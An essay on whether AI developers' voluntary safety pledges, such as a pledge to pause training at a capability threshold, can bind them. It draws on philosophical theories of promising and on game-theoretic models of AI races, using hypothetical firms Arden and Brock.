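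Zhang also questions how a practice could start. If nobody is obliged to keep promises until most people accept the practice, the first people to make promises had no obligation to keep them, and the custom might never have spread. Zhang sees one way out for the practice view, which is that enough early promisors wrongly believed they were bound. Hume has a better answer. His farmers keep their word at first because they want help again next year, and the moral obligation comes once the custom is established. Rawls doesn't need to explain how the practice began, because he requires only that a just practice exist.

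### What a practice of pledging would need

A practice can help with Arden's pledges only if it contains something Arden can't rewrite. Arden can repeal C0, C1 and C2 because it wrote them, but it can't repeal the rules of a practice it shares with others, just as one batter can't abolish the third strike. H. L. A. Hart's account of the basic rule of a legal system relies on a similar idea. Suppose developers and the public generally accepted that a company could weaken a pledge only after ninety days' notice, and not at all after a model had reached the threshold. Arden could no longer repeal C0 on Monday and train past X on Tuesday. If it tried, people would treat the repeal as a breach, so *A*, its loss from amending the pledge, would rise towards *B*, its loss from breaking it.

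Rawls holds that a rule of this kind exists in a society when people more or less regularly act on it. Such a practice among developers would need shared rules for revising pledges. All twelve policies that METR compared provided for updates, but that is a similarity between documents, and the procedures differ. The main similarity between OpenAI's and Anthropic's procedures is that each company may change its own pledge. A practice built on that rule would bind developers to very little.

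People would also have to criticise developers for breaking pledges, and treat the breach as a reason for criticism in itself. There is better evidence of this. Habryka held Anthropic to account for abandoning its pledge while agreeing that it should abandon it. Anthropic itself disclosed even a harmless three-day delay in testing, which suggests it thought the rule mattered apart from its effects. But the critics were mostly outsiders, and many of Anthropic's defenders denied that there had been a breach. People who disagree about whether changing a pledge breaks it do not yet share the rules of a practice, even if they agree that breaking a pledge is wrong.

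The least developed part of this view is its account of how a promisor is released. Ordinarily, the promisor asks the promisee for release, but OpenAI and Anthropic can each change their pledges without the consent of anyone outside their own governance. The escape clauses come closest to a recognized ground for release, but they release the developer when a rival acts recklessly, even though the people the pledge was meant to protect might then want the developer to remain bound.

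Even with all these rules, each developer would have to believe that the others would follow them. Rawls warns that cooperation is especially unstable when keeping the rules is dangerous while others break them, and gives disarmament agreements as his example. A pause has the same weakness if the developers who observe it expect to fall behind one that doesn't.

However, developers may not need their own practice to be bound. The public already has one for promises, and a company that says "we promise" to people who understand those words is using it. Under that practice, only the promisee can release the promisor. Companies also publish policies, and people generally accept that a company may revise its own. Much of the argument over Anthropic's pledge is about whether it was a promise or a policy.

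## The view that a pledge binds because it is owed to others

A developer that promises somebody something seems to owe it to that person, who can insist on it or release the developer from it. Some philosophers think this relation makes the promise binding. If they are right, the regress can stop there. Arden would have to pause because of what it had done to or with other people, and this obligation would not depend on a further pledge or an established practice of promising.

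### Leading someone to count on you

Scanlon's expectation-based account rests on a principle about people whom we have deliberately led to count on us, which he calls Principle F. Suppose Mei, a safety researcher, will take a job at Arden only if she is sure that it will pause at X. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon’s Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, sets out the principle's six conditions, which in this case come to the following:

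1. Arden deliberately leads Mei to expect that it will pause at X unless she agrees otherwise.
2. Arden knows that she wants to be assured of this.
3. Arden is trying to assure her, and has good reason to think it has succeeded.
4. Mei knows that Arden has these beliefs and intentions.
5. Arden intends her to know this, and knows that she does.
6. Mei knows that Arden has this further knowledge and intention.

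If all six hold, Arden must pause unless it has a special justification for not doing so or Mei agrees that it need not.

Conditions 2 and 3 stop the principle from turning every remark about the future into a duty. Van Roojen imagines telling someone that he is going to the hardware store, then realising halfway there that he needs the auto parts shop. He is free to go there instead, because his listener probably wanted no assurance and he wasn't trying to give any. Conditions 4 to 6 require both parties to know that the assurance is wanted and intended.

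Scanlon argues that nobody could reasonably reject Principle F. As Passi (2023) explains in *Promising by Normative Assurance*, people who want assurance have no reason to object to it, and people who give assurance benefit from being able to bind themselves when they choose. The promisee need not lose anything by a breach except the assurance. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) add that Principle F requires the promisor to keep the promise, whereas Scanlon's weaker principles would allow a warning instead. So Arden couldn't satisfy Principle F by telling Mei a few months ahead that it no longer planned to pause.

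### The charge of circularity

Kolodny and Wallace object that Principle F faces the circularity that threatens any theory based on trust. Mei is supposed to expect a pause because Arden would violate the principle by not pausing, but condition 1 holds only if she already expects a pause. Michael Pratt had argued earlier, in *Scanlon on Promising*, that all theories of this type reach a logical impasse.

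The circle does not arise when the promisor can point to independent reasons for doing what they promise. In Passi's example, someone who wants you to believe they will sell you their horse can mention that they need the money. But we often ask for promises because such reasons are missing, and Arden's commercial reasons at X will probably favour more training.

Scanlon's answer relies on other moral duties, such as the duty not to mislead people. These give Arden a reason to form a real intention to pause. Mei can see that Arden has this reason, so she has some reason to expect a pause, and Principle F then applies and strengthens her expectation. Kolodny and Wallace reply that these duties only forbid leading people to form certain expectations, and do not require anyone to live up to the expectations they have created (reported in Roth 2016, *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*).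 Arden could sincerely announce a pause and then change its mind without violating any of them. Kolodny and Wallace conclude that only a practice of promising can give Mei enough reason to expect a pause.

If people generally tell the truth about their intentions, Arden's announcement gives Mei a weak reason to expect a pause, and van Roojen thinks that is enough to start with. Principle F then applies weakly, which gives Arden a further reason to pause and Mei a further reason to expect it. He compares this to an experiment in which the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a partner in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station. Going there made sense only if the partner would go too, and the partner was reasoning in the same way, yet neither was being irrational.

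Suppose, for illustration, that Arden's announced intention alone makes a pause 20 percent likely, and that its respect for Principle F adds up to 60 percentage points, in proportion to Mei's confidence *p*. Her confidence then matches the actual likelihood only if *p* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.5. If the announcement contributed nothing, the only solution would be zero, as Kolodny and Wallace fear. Van Roojen's reply therefore seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it does not guarantee that Mei can be very confident. If Arden's respect for the principle could add only 10 points, her confidence would settle at about 22 percent.

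Roth defends Scanlon differently, arguing that someone who accepts a promise thereby intends the promisor to keep it. On one view of intention, anyone who intends something also expects it to happen, without needing evidence. When you decide to go to the supermarket, for example, you expect to end up there without inferring it from your route. If Mei accepts Arden's promise, then her acceptance itself supplies the expectation that Principle F needs. This may work for a recruit who shakes hands on an offer, but most readers of a safety framework never accept a promise.

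### Promises nobody believes

Even if Principle F isn't circular, it may give the wrong result in some cases. Encarnacion's *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising* (2024) defends Scanlon against Kolodny and Wallace but objects that Scanlon's theory implies that some people can't make binding promises when they clearly can. Scanlon discusses a spendthrift who has broken so many promises that a lender doesn't expect repayment. Principle F creates no duty in this case, and Scanlon suggests that the borrower owes the money for other reasons, such as gratitude.

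Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, is unconvinced that a promise binds only if the person receiving it expects it to be kept. A lender may insist that the money is a loan, not a gift, and believe that the borrower's promise is sincere, yet still expect not to be repaid. She also asks how someone with a bad record could become trustworthy again if other people's disbelief prevented them from making a binding promise.

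Williams and Freund never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so under Principle F Anthropic owed them nothing, however plainly it had promised. The principle would therefore let a developer reduce its duties by becoming less credible, which can't be right.

Lewinsohn (2021), *Limited Assurance*, argues that the principle also creates duties where there are none. A student called Jacob reassures his worried father by listing the reasons he won't join the army: he opposes the war, has bad shins and plans to go to university with his girlfriend. Later the relationship ends, he changes his mind about the war and he decides to enlist. Jacob seems to have met all six conditions, but he never gave his word, and Lewinsohn denies that he owes it to his father not to enlist. Developers often reassure people in the same way. If Arden tells Mei that it will surely pause because a disaster would ruin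 the company, it has given her an argument about its interests, which may change.

Passi's remedy is to change what the promisor assures the promisee of. Arden would assure Mei that she would be wronged if it didn't pause. She would have to accept this assurance freely, but she could do so while doubting that Arden would pause. This handles the case of the spendthrift and probably that of Jacob, who never suggested that enlisting would wrong his father. But it seems to face a new version of the old charge, because Mei needs a reason to believe that a breach would wrong her before her belief can help make that true. One could avoid the problem by dropping the requirement that Mei believe this and holding that Arden creates the duty directly.

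### A power to create duties

Joseph Raz, David Owens and Seana Shiffrin hold that people have a "normative power" to bind themselves by communicating that they are doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz defines such a power as an ability to change duties or rights by acts intended to change them, which people have because it is valuable for them to have it. He thinks the power to promise gives us more control over our lives and helps us cooperate. Owens emphasises the promisee's interest in authority. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may want that right for its own sake, apart from wanting to know whether I will get home.

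Shiffrin argues from close relationships. Suppose two friends are thinking of moving to the same city. The first wants to go only if the second does, and the second has several attractive alternatives. If neither could promise, the first friend might offer favours, keep arguing or withdraw to avoid disappointment, and any of these could harm the friendship. By promising to move, the second friend gives up the right to decide on the merits alone, which settles the question. Shiffrin concludes that we must have the power to promise, because we couldn't conduct relationships decently and as equals without it.

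Hume's objection to creating duties by an act of will also applies here. A modern critic can add that "normative power" is only a name for the ability that needed explaining. Shiffrin replies that we routinely accept a similar power. When you consent to a medical examination, your words alone permit what would otherwise be an assault. The comparison helps, but a promise gives someone else a new claim, while consent mainly gives up a protection you already had.

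A critic might also say that a power can be valuable without existing. Doctors can't cure patients by declaring them well, however useful that would be. But duties differ from diseases, because what people owe one another may well depend on what it would be good for them to be able to demand. Shiffrin also considers the objection that her argument shows only that people ought to set up a convention of promising. She answers that conceding this gives up much of what made the practice view distinctive.

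The complaint that the theory merely renames the puzzle therefore seems too strong. The theory explains why a promise can bind even if nobody believes it, and why the promisee decides whether to release the promisor. It also gives the regress a reasonable place to stop, because a power is not another pledge and Arden can't repeal the fact that it used that power. The theory is weakest where it infers that the power exists from the value of having it, an inference a determined sceptic can still reject.

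Raz notes that the value of such powers needs a somewhat different explanation when institutions hold them. The friends Shiffrin discusses have little in common with Arden and its readers, but Owens's idea applies well to Arden's case. People who would bear the risks of a dangerous model have an interest in deciding, as well as predicting, whether Arden trains it.

Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, adds that a promise rules some considerations out of the promisor's deliberations. If you have promised to go on holiday with me, you shouldn't weigh the appeal of a later invitation, though you may consider an injury as a reason to cancel. You may be justified on balance in cancelling and still wrong me if your reasons include ones you promised to ignore. This makes sense of Habryka's view that Anthropic was right to drop its pledge and still broke a promise. The profits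 from further training seem to be a reason the pledge ruled out, like the later invitation, while evidence that a lone pause would endanger the public seems closer to the injury, which may be considered.

### Commitments that people make together

Margaret Gilbert thinks promises belong to a wider class of commitments that no single person creates. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) begins with an example of a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and criticises herself when she notices. Her decision gives her a reason to go to the cafe until she changes her mind, which she can do whenever she likes.

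A joint commitment arises when two or more people openly express their readiness to commit themselves together, and all of them know this. If Bob asks Lily to dance and she agrees, they are jointly committed without doing anything more. Because they created the commitment together, neither can cancel it alone. Each also has the standing to demand that the other conform and to rebuke the other for failing to, although making the demand may sometimes be unjustified. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, holds that people acting together need one another's agreement to leave early.

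Andersen and Andersen, in *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments*, retell Gilbert's main example. Queenie and Rom are walking to a nearby town to shop, and halfway there Queenie says she is going no further. Rom is taken aback, because she can't decide that by herself. If she had asked whether he minded, he would have reacted differently.

On this theory, a promise is a joint commitment by promisor and promisee to a plan on which the promisor performs. If Arden and Mei had made a joint commitment, Arden could not repeal C0 on Monday, because half of the authority behind it would be Mei's. Roth raises the difficulty that a promisee can normally release the promisor single-handedly, while parties to a joint commitment have to cancel it together. Gilbert allows background understandings that let one party cancel, so she could say that promising includes one in the promisee's favour. The understanding,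 and not the joint commitment alone, would then explain the promisee's special position.

Developers that sign the same text do not necessarily make a joint commitment. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *A Theory of Political Obligation* explains, each party must realise that it will owe certain conduct to the others. The seven companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 may each have been addressing the government, in which case they made seven parallel pledges. The evidence for a joint commitment would be better if Google thought it could rebuke Meta on its own behalf for a lapse, or if Meta thought it needed Google's permission to withdraw. The safety frameworks are even weaker evidence of a joint commitment, since each company amends its own. Gilbert says that expressions of readiness need not be conditional, which may matter for developers waiting for each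 other to commit.

A real joint commitment would still have limits. Gilbert is inclined to think that when one party violates it, the others may usually either treat it as void or keep it in force. If two friends agree to go to the beach today and the cinema tomorrow, and one skips the beach, the other no longer has to go to the cinema. Andersen and Andersen add a case in which three friends have arranged to make lasagne together, but a violent storm makes the roads dangerous. The host ought not to rebuke the others for staying at home, but if the others had a storm-proof vehicle, they would have to use it. By the same reasoning, a developer that could not provide the required security by itself should ask governments or other developers for help before dropping out.

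### Who could release a developer

All three accounts require a promisee, and a published pledge rarely names one. Being able to read the pledge doesn't make someone a promisee. In Roth's example, a speaker tells a whole meeting that he is promising Justin to distribute some reports by the end of the week. Everyone hears him and may expect the reports, but only Justin can release him from the promise.

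*Staff* have the clearest claim. A company that tells a recruit in person that it will pause, knowing that she wants this assurance before she accepts the job, could meet every condition of Principle F. Those who say they took jobs because of Anthropic's pledge would have a claim if their conversations went like this. But each person could release the company only from what it owed them personally, so a current employee who welcomes a revision can't waive the claim of a colleague who has left.

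*Customers* are weaker candidates, because many of them mainly want access to better models, which a pause would delay. A customer who asked for an assurance about safety before signing a contract would be a stronger candidate, and could say clearly whether it released the developer.

*The public* has most at stake, but most people have never read a safety framework, so Arden and the public lack the mutual knowledge that Principle F requires. Roth thinks promises normally need acceptance. He suspects that if a politician's promise to an electorate binds without anyone accepting it, the politician doesn't owe its performance to the voters in the usual way. Shiffrin requires only that promisees have an easy opportunity to reject the promise, which allows a promise to the public. But it is then hard to see who could release the developer. If every member of the public had to agree, release would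 be impossible even when a pause was doing harm.

Governments can accept a developer's promise, keep a record of it and release the developer from it through a recognised procedure. A developer can also make a promise to a government for the public's benefit, much as you might promise a parent that you will look after their child. But a government eager for faster progress might release a developer when the people at risk would not.

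*Rivals* want assurance if they are considering restraint themselves, but they would be poor judges of when to enforce a pledge to pause and when to waive it. Karnofsky thought some of Anthropic's competitors would have welcomed its lone pause as a chance to get ahead, so they might hold it to a pledge that had become pointless. Two developers that had promised each other to pause might have the opposite incentive, because both could profit by releasing each other from the promise. Neither would then have wronged the other by resuming.

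A developer that wanted its pledge to protect the public would therefore do best to make it to a body that acts for the public and does not profit from the release. It could also make the same promise separately to its staff, who would keep their own claims if that body stopped holding the developer to the pledge.

### The right to revise

Most developers publicly reserve the right to change their pledges. On the power view, an unlimited right to do so comes close to cancelling the promise. *The Mental States First Theory of Promising* gives the example of someone who promises to come to your band's show but warns that they may change their plans if they get a better offer. This doesn't seem to be a genuine promise. If Arden can release itself whenever it likes, its pledge gives nobody else authority over its decision.

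Arden may still owe its readers the procedure it described, so that secretly training past X would wrong them even though openly repealing C0 first would not. On Gilbert's account, the comparable case is a version of the shopping trip in which Queenie gets Rom to agree beforehand that she may stop whenever she wants, so she does nothing wrong by stopping. But she has that freedom because Rom agreed to it, and a clause that a company prints in its own policy has no such effect on people who had no part in it.

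For Scanlon, what a developer owes depends on what it led people to expect. A reader who knew that Arden could revise C0 for any reason could expect a pause only if Arden hadn't revised C0 by then. Another reader might have understood the revision clause as a right to correct details and respond to new research. That understanding would be reasonable if Arden called the policy a living document while assuring recruits that it would really pause. Arden would then owe those recruits more than the clause suggests, because it had led them to discount the clause.

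C1 is the pledge not to weaken C0. If Arden makes C1 to Mei, it gives up its right to release itself from C0. It doesn't need C2 to protect C1, because only Mei can release it from C1. A meta-commitment to an outsider can therefore take away Arden's right to repeal C0, which a stack of pledges under Arden's own control could not do.

### Promises by a company

A company can owe such a promise only if the promise survives changes of leadership. Gilbert's theory offers one account of how it could. A group can have a joint commitment that its members don't personally favour. It can also authorise one member to create new commitments for everyone, as when Jane tells her husband to decide where they will go and he agrees. Arden's directors could authorise its chief executive to make promises for the company in the same way, and a successor would then take over a company that was already committed.

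Ordinary business practice supports the view that a company's pledge still binds it after its leaders change. A new chief executive can't disown the company's loans just because a predecessor signed them. If a change of leaders ended a company's promises, its board could escape any promise by replacing the chief executive. The company also keeps much of what it gained from the pledge, including staff the pledge helped it recruit.

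It is harder to tell who speaks for a company. An engineer who assures a friend that the policy is unbreakable may have no authority to make promises for the company. But if senior managers know that staff tell recruits this and let it continue, the company shares responsibility for what the recruits believe. Karnofsky's admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of a binding pledge makes it harder for Anthropic to blame careless employees.

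Owens holds that people who break an obligation should normally feel guilty, and that others may blame them. Outsiders can blame Arden, and its managers can apologise on its behalf, but a manager who arrived after the pledge may feel no guilt about breaking it. The company would owe the pause as much as before, but its managers would be less moved by the conscience that often leads people to keep their promises.

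## The view that incentives do the binding

Some theorists think a pledge needs no support beyond the parties' incentives. A manager who would feel no guilt about breaking a predecessor's pledge may still keep it because breaking it would leave the company worse off. On this view, Arden is bound to pause if pausing is its best response to what the others are doing and what they would do if it kept training. When the same holds for every party, their strategies form an equilibrium, in which no party gains by deviating alone. Arden then needs no second pledge to hold it to the first, because it has no incentive to break the first.

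The idea goes back to Hobbes, who wrote in Part II of *Leviathan* that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words" and wanted a common power to make people keep their covenants.

Three centuries later, Thomas Schelling asked how parties with no common ruler, such as rival nuclear powers, could bind themselves. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that a promise or threat influences other people only if it is *credible*, meaning that they expect the speaker to carry it out when the time comes. A general can make a commitment credible by burning the bridge behind his troops, and Arden could do so by posting a bond. Schelling also argued that rivals may restrain each other without such a device if they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) apply this point to AI companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

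On this view, a developer's losses from escaping, amending or breaking a pledge (*E*, *A* and *B*) come mostly from how others react. If Brock would start racing as soon as Arden weakened C0, whatever Arden called the change, Arden would gain nothing by amending the pledge instead of breaking it.

### A race in many rounds

Suppose Arden and Brock each choose every quarter whether to show restraint or race. The payoffs below are invented, and Arden's comes first.

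| | Brock restrains itself | Brock races |
|---|---|---|
| **Arden restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Arden races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, Arden does better by racing, whatever Brock does. Racing gets Arden 5 instead of 3 if Brock doesn't race, and 1 instead of 0 if Brock does. The same is true for Brock, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* made the comparison in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition acknowledging that no company was in a position to slow down alone.

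Repeating the game can change the result. Suppose both developers follow a grim trigger rule, under which each shows restraint until either one races, and then both race forever. Arden's choice then depends on its discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 next quarter is worth δ to Arden today. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the race will end before next quarter.

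If Arden races this quarter, it gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. From next quarter on it gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 every quarter. Today that loss is worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if the loss is at least as large as the gain:

2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, so δ ≥ 1 − δ, so δ ≥ 0.5.

Brock doesn't have to promise to punish Arden, because once Arden is racing permanently, Brock gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it will want to race anyway. The regress stops there. Hume's farmers are in much the same position, because a farmer who breaks his word can expect no more help.

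Now suppose Brock takes one quarter longer to find out. Arden gains 2 this quarter and 2 again next quarter, worth 2 + 2δ today. Its losses start a quarter later, so they are worth only 2δ²/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if

2δ²/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 2δ, so δ² ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + δ) = 1 − δ², so δ² ≥ 0.5.

That requires a δ of at least about 0.71. If Arden could race for a whole year before Brock reacted, δ would have to be at least about 0.84.

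Punishment can't deter a breach that wins a large enough lasting lead. Suppose a single quarter of racing lets Arden earn 5 every quarter from then on, whatever Brock does. Breach is then worth 5/(1 − δ) and restraint 3/(1 − δ), so breach is worth more for every δ below 1. Patience doesn't help, because a patient company also values the lead more.

A smaller lead would be enough to make restraint fail. If Arden earns *L* in every quarter after the breach, restraint holds only if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ*L*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(5 − *L*) ≥ 2. With *L* = 2, δ has to be at least 0.67. Once *L* reaches 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

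### Punishing those who fail to punish

Racing is in Brock's interest, but many punishments are inconvenient for whoever imposes them. Customers would have to give up a useful model, and a trust would have to halt a run that its own company wanted. If they would punish Arden only because somebody would otherwise punish them, whoever would punish them also needs a reason to do so.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this regress. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Hurwicz denies that an equilibrium automatically enforces itself. People who think it does usually consider only the moves that the rules allow. A player with nothing to gain from any legal move might still gain by cheating, and an official might gain by ignoring the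 cheating. We can tell whether the rules will hold only after adding these options to the game.

He then offers a way to stop the regress. Suppose guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. If guard 1 also watches guard 3, three guards are enough, provided that being watched keeps a guard honest. Voters can complete a similar circle, since the police watch the citizens, elected officials supervise the police, and citizens can vote those officials out. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Senior judicial officials broke up the scheme with a sting operation, and he thinks it reasonable to believe they did so out of self-interest, because it advanced their careers.

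In *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018), the economist Kaushik Basu treats the enforcer as a player with interests of its own. In one game, two citizens get 7 each if they cooperate and 2 each if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the other gets 1. An enforcer can either fine every defector 2 or ignore defection. If anyone defects, the enforcer gets 2 by ignoring it and 1 by imposing the fine. If both cooperate, the enforcer gets 1 if it was ready to fine defectors and 0 if it was not. The game has two equilibria. In one, both citizens defect and the enforcer does nothing. In the other, both cooperate and the enforcer stands ready to fine them if they defect.

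Basu concludes that a law works by leading people to expect a particular equilibrium. Odorović (2020), reviewing his book, objects that Basu never explains why a police officer would enforce the law. If the officer fears a superior, the model should include that fear. It is also hard to see why a superior would punish an officer for ignoring a law that did not exist.

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, offer a possible answer. They imagine a law that makes everyone pay 12.27 percent of their income in tax. If tax officials, judges and jailors all behaved as if this law existed, a judge who refused to sentence a tax evader could lose their job even if no legislature had passed the law. They also give real cases where conduct departed from the law. California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States had taken the territory from Mexico, and almost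 everybody in Connecticut ignored a ban on contraceptives. Their account answers Odorović's doubt about whether such punishment is possible without a law, but it doesn't explain how people come to expect the punishment.

A circle of guards avoids the problem of Anne and Breanna, who each offer to lend sugar that neither has. Each guard wants to keep a job or stay out of prison, and those motives come from outside the circle. The circle consists only of expectations about what others will do. Premise 3 of the regress argument, that only another binding pledge can make a pledge binding, is therefore false if "binding" means giving Arden a sufficient motive. But the whole circle can also fail, because if guard 1 expects guard 2 to be asleep, guard 1 may as well take the treasure.

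The guards can come from inside the group. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom agreed with Hobbes that enforcement matters but not that it requires a sovereign. As Hurwicz notes, she and her colleagues James Walker and Roy Gardner stressed that members of a group can enforce its rules on one another. Farmers who share an irrigation canal, for example, have good reason to watch for a neighbour taking too much water, and they are there to see it. AI developers have a similar reason to watch their rivals but can see much less, because a rival can train a model for months before anyone outside knows.

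### Models of AI races

The most direct test of whether voluntary commitments could work this way comes from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that do well. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff each round to take precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

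When the race is short and the prize is much larger than any earnings along the way, *s* and *p* largely determine the result. Two unsafe developers share the prize as two safe ones do, but they reach it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The pair is therefore better off safe if (1 − *p*)*s* < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. A developer deciding for itself has more reason to cut corners, because it wins the whole prize if its rival is safe. Safe conduct spreads on its own only if *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), a threshold that also appears in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), an earlier paper by Han and others. If *s* is 1.5, developers cut corners against their joint interest when the risk *p* is between about 33 and 78 percent.

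Han and colleagues then let the two developers commit to safety before they start, if both agree. A developer that commits and then cheats loses speed, and a rival that punishes it may lose some speed too. A developer that refuses to commit can race without penalty. Han and colleagues compare five strategies: commit and punish cheats, commit without punishing, commit and cheat, race openly, and stay safe without committing.

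When risk is low, developers that race openly come to dominate. In the lower part of the range where private and joint interests conflict, developers that commit and punish cheats dominate instead. At higher risk, most developers stay safe without committing. The results are similar if an outside institution does the punishing. But cheats can survive when punishment slows the punisher and the cheat equally.

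We learn more about the regress from the version with peer punishment, because the punishers have to do well enough for others to copy them, even though some developers commit and leave the punishing to them. In the other version, Han and colleagues assume that the institution will act. They also make each disaster fall only on the developer that took the risk. The outcome they call collectively preferred is therefore the one that is best for the developers, and it could be terrible for everyone else.

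In the two-player game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe players get 2 each per round and safe players get 1, before counting the risk of disaster. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players therefore do better by always being safe only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent.

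As the title indicates, players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. A player who does this after a rival has cut corners may be punishing the rival or trying to catch up. If the aim is to catch up, the player would react the same way to a lead the rival had won fairly, and mutual restraint could collapse even if no one had broken a commitment. Using language models as simulated players may not settle which motive is at work, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that leading models adopted extreme policies in the same kind of race.

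In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would wipe out all their future profits. If the risk is low enough, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, and at high levels restraint is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not. Faster safety research and greater patience also favour restraint.

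In the intermediate case, companies can get stuck racing. In one numerical example, a company with a small lead faces a rival that always races. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races straight away. This tiny difference is enough to make the leader race, even though each company would do better if both showed lasting restraint.

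For a version of the model in which the risk has a moderate ceiling, Fudenberg and Koh prove that a grim trigger can sustain restraint exactly when each company does at least as well under restraint as under mutual racing. They then let companies hide new models until deployment. A longer delay before deployment gives a company that cheats more time to build a lead. At intermediate risk, restraint fails once the delay passes a critical length, though at high enough risk it can survive any delay. Outside evaluators working within each company could help by revealing progress sooner.

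*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which stopping is irreversible and each company may doubt whether its rival is rational. With little trust, every equilibrium leads to an endless race and certain disaster. With more trust, stopping at once can also be an equilibrium. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it also reduces what each company loses by waiting until the other has stopped.

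### Stability and obligation

An arrangement can be stable without creating any duty to take part in it. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper*, Basu describes people who follow caste rules they don't believe in because others would ostracise them if they didn't. Those others may take part only because they fear the same treatment. Each person is doing what is best for them given how the others behave, but none of them has a duty to ostracise anyone. Conversely, a son who made a secret promise to his dying father seems bound to keep it even though he would lose nothing by breaking it.

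A defender of the incentive view can accept both points, because incentives are meant to explain whether Arden will pause, not whether it owes anyone a pause. Incentives can still strengthen an obligation indirectly. On Scanlon's theory, Arden's duty to Mei depends on her confidence that it will pause. If Arden's incentives raised the starting likelihood in the earlier example from 20 to 30 percent, her confidence would settle at 75 percent instead of 50. But this doesn't make incentives a source of duty, and the incentive view gives Arden no reason to regret a breach once it becomes profitable.

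### Which equilibrium?

In the quarterly race, if Brock always races, Arden's best reply is to race too. So endless racing is an equilibrium at every discount factor, including those at which restraint is also possible. Showing that a pledge could support itself therefore doesn't show that it will.

The usual reply is that public statements help people settle on one equilibrium. Mailath and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who all want to eat together. When one of them suggests an Italian restaurant, everyone goes there, although the suggestion changes nobody's tastes and costs nothing to make. On the incentive view, a pledge's words don't bind anyone, but they could have the same effect by establishing what counts as a breach, so that each developer knows when to expect a reaction.

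The comparison fits less well if some developers would rather race, as Karnofsky suspected of some of Anthropic's rivals. If Brock prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, the threat of a race will not deter it, and repetition will not help. But there is some evidence that some developers would prefer mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These statements are easy to make, so they are only weak evidence of what either company would do.

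Endless punishment also has a credibility problem. After a breach, Arden and Brock would both gain by ending the race, since each would get 3 again instead of 1. If Arden expects Brock to forgive it, the threat to race forever fails Schelling's test.

A penalty that benefits Brock would avoid this. Suppose Arden must make amends for a breach by restraining itself for one quarter while Brock races. Brock gets 5 that quarter, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. Arden gains 2 from the breach and loses 3 a quarter later, so the threat deters it if 3δ ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 0.67. In an AI race, though, this penalty lets Brock do what the pledges were meant to prevent. The grim trigger is worse, because both developers then race and the public, which broke no pledge, bears much of the risk.

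### A race that someone can win

Cooperation in a repeated game depends on a later round in which players can punish a breach. If both developers know which quarter will be the last, neither can be punished for racing in it, so both race. Since they expect this, they have nothing to lose by racing in the quarter before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier quarter. An uncertain ending avoids this argument, but a decisive prize still weakens the incentive for restraint, because the winner may no longer need its rivals' cooperation.

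One reply is to design agreements so that the first to leave gains little. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses agreements between two major states or blocs, judges their stability by how much the first defector would improve its chance of winning. If both sides can resume restricted work quickly, leaving first brings only a small head start, so even an agreement that either side could abandon overnight may be stable. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) suggests that repeatedly renewing short agreements could also make it easier to agree, because parties that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to cooperate, although its model doesn't cover repeated renewals.

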